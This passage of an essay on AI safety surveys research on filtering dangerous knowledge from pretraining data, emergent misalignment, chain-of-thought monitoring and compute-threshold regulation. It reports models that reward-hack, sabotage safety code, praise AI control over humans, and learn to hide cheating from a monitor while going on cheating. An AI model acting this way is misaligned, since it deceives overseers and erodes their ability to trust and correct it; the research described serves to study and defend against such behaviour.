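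They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, mostly from the web collection that Li and colleagues had built for DataComp-LM. The models trained on filtered data ran for slightly more than one epoch, so that they saw as many tokens as the model trained on unfiltered data. All the models therefore had the same number of parameters, tokens and compute, and differed only in the content of their training data.

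The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered model on questions used as a proxy for knowledge of biological weapons. When the models had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives, the filtered ones did no better than chance. The researchers found no loss of ability outside biology. They then tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The models resisted this for up to 10,000 steps, while attackers can usually undo safeguards added after pretraining within a few hundred steps.

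Hazardous biological knowledge and general ability were closely correlated among the models that Ren and colleagues tested. But O'Brien and colleagues reduced the knowledge without changing general ability. Larger models had evidently gained both because both could be learned from the training text, not because one requires the other.

A filtered model can still use hazardous information that someone supplies in the prompt, for instance through a search tool. Adding a safeguard after pretraining helped with this, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that used both retraining and supplied text. The tests used only multiple-choice knowledge questions and fairly weak models. Even 10,000 steps is not much training for a determined attacker, although collecting suitable text may be expensive. The dataset used in these attacks and its accompanying tests cost more than $200,000 to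 produce, according to their makers.

Filtering also seems to work better for facts than for behaviour. Two other groups removed toxic and harmful text from pretraining data and found that the models were sometimes easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model learns precise facts from a few documents but can pick up a tendency such as rudeness or compliance from almost anywhere. If so, this kind of separation is possible for dangerous knowledge but not for bad goals, which worry Soares most.

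### Equal totals and different behaviour

Developers influence a model's goals mainly through its training data. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue in *You Are What You Eat* that nobody understands this influence well enough. Two networks can perform equally well on the training data but compute their answers differently, so they may behave differently in new situations. The paper compares training to industrial chemistry. Engineers control the ingredients and conditions and can predict the loss from scaling laws, but unlike chemists, they do not know in advance what properties the model will have.

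The argument has a mathematical part, which comes from a branch of statistics called singular learning theory. Suppose training could arrive at a simple solution that is subtly wrong or a complicated one that is right. For a learner that follows the rules of Bayesian probability, the log-odds in favour of the simple solution after n examples are approximately

n × (ℓ_right − ℓ_simple) + (λ_right − λ_simple) × log n

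Here ℓ is a solution's average loss and λ measures its complexity. The first part is negative because the right solution has lower loss, and its size grows in proportion to n. The second is positive because the simple solution has lower complexity, but it grows only with the logarithm of n. If the losses differ by 0.001 and the complexities by 50, the learner favors the simple but wrong solution until it has seen about 670,000 examples.

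More data solves the problem in that example. But if the two solutions have equal loss on the training data, the first part disappears, and more data of the same kind only strengthens the preference for the simple solution. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge that developers do not train networks by Bayesian inference, so this is a possible explanation of how alignment could fail rather than a prediction. It does show why a network with low loss on a large dataset may still behave badly elsewhere.

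Experiments have found that small differences in data can cause large differences in behaviour. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant answers a programming request with insecure code and does not mention the flaw. On a selected set of open-ended questions unrelated to programming, the resulting model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including praise for AI control over humans, while the original model gave none.

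The most informative control kept the insecure code and the number of examples the same but changed the requests, so that the user asked for flawed code for a computer security class. Training on these examples produced almost no misalignment. However, even the original requests did not produce misalignment consistently. The misaligned model still gave acceptable answers most of the time, and the effect was weaker in some other models.

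Later work found the same effect with other data and other kinds of training. In 2025, Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced it by training models as small as half a billion parameters on bad medical advice. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic let a model learn to cheat on programming tasks during reinforcement learning. It then misbehaved in other ways, such as sabotaging code for safety research. When the researchers added a line to the prompt to tell the model that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still cheated, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%.

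A one-line change to a prompt does not show up in the totals for parameters, compute and data. It is also not an obvious way to make a model more capable, which suggests that some of the details that determine safety differ from those that determine ability. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), from OpenAI, provides more evidence of this. It identifies a pattern of activity inside misaligned models that is associated with disreputable characters, and uses it to detect and steer the misbehaviour. Training on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to reverse the misalignment. Contrary to what Soares would expect, this interpretability research helped with steering and has no known use for building stronger models. But the misbehaviour was easy to see, so it is a much easier problem than the hidden goals he describes.

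OpenAI's use of automated graders is another example. Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, which people or programs can check for signs of cheating. In September 2026, OpenAI said that it keeps this text from the automated graders that score its models during reinforcement learning. It does so because of an experiment that Baker and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2025. When they penalized a model for thoughts about cheating, it learned to leave those thoughts out and often went on cheating.

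Two companies could therefore run reinforcement learning with the same model, tasks and compute, and one could end up with a model whose reasoning is informative while the other's is misleading, even though the two might score similarly. To tell which is which, an outsider would have to know what information each grader was given, and for now has to rely on the companies' own accounts.

### Laws that use training compute as a measure of danger

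Lawmakers cannot easily write rules about such details, and some have used training compute instead. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose systemic risk. Its developer must test it for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The developer can contest the presumption. The European Commission can change the threshold, and can apply the same duties to a model below it because of its abilities or number of users.

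Whether a model exceeds the compute threshold can depend on how its parameters are counted. DeepSeek-V3 was among the best models of its time, but its pretraining used only about a third of the threshold. Mistakenly counting all its stored parameters, instead of just the active ones, would put it at six times the threshold.

Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, criticized rules based on training compute thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Small models often outperform larger, older ones, and better data, distillation and extra computation when answering all improve models in ways that a count of training operations doesn't measure. She recommended thresholds that change as the field does, along with an index that combines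 several measures of risk.

In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended a limited use of compute thresholds in regulation. Regulators can estimate training compute before training begins, check it from outside and measure it cheaply. A high threshold also spares small developers, because large training runs are expensive. Heim and Koessler would use the threshold only as a first filter, to decide which models to examine more closely. Tests of the model itself would then determine what its developer has to do.

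The evidence on hazardous knowledge fits this position well. In Ren and colleagues' sample, training compute alone ranked models almost perfectly by their knowledge of biological threats, so a regulator with no other information could reasonably have started with the models trained on the most compute. The regulator should not rely on compute alone, however, because O'Brien and colleagues' models trained on filtered data show that a model with the same compute can lack that knowledge. A compute threshold can also miss dangerous models below it, and tests that apply only above the threshold will not catch them.

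That gap widens as methods improve. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026), who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, considers a much stricter regime, in which governments ban training above a set amount of compute and monitor large clusters of AI chips. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At the lower rate, a model that takes 10²⁵ operations to train today would take 3.7 × 10²³ in three years, not much more than GPT-3 did. At the higher rate it would take less than 5 × 10¹⁹, which is hard to believe. Even the lower rate would force governments to keep reducing the limit and to monitor smaller and smaller clusters.

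Barnett adds that developers might get around a limit by learning to spread a training run across many small clusters, or by letting a permitted model reason for longer until it shows dangerous abilities. Lowering the limit after someone has trained a dangerous model would come too late, because a system that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a handful, and nobody can prove that every copy is gone.

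For these reasons, Barnett thinks that any restraint lasting more than a few months would probably need restrictions on research as well as compute, ideally only on work that raises general ability. He doesn't specify exactly what the restrictions should cover. Officials would have to decide in advance whether to restrict studies of how transformers copy text or how people rate a chatbot's answers, both of which began as safety research.
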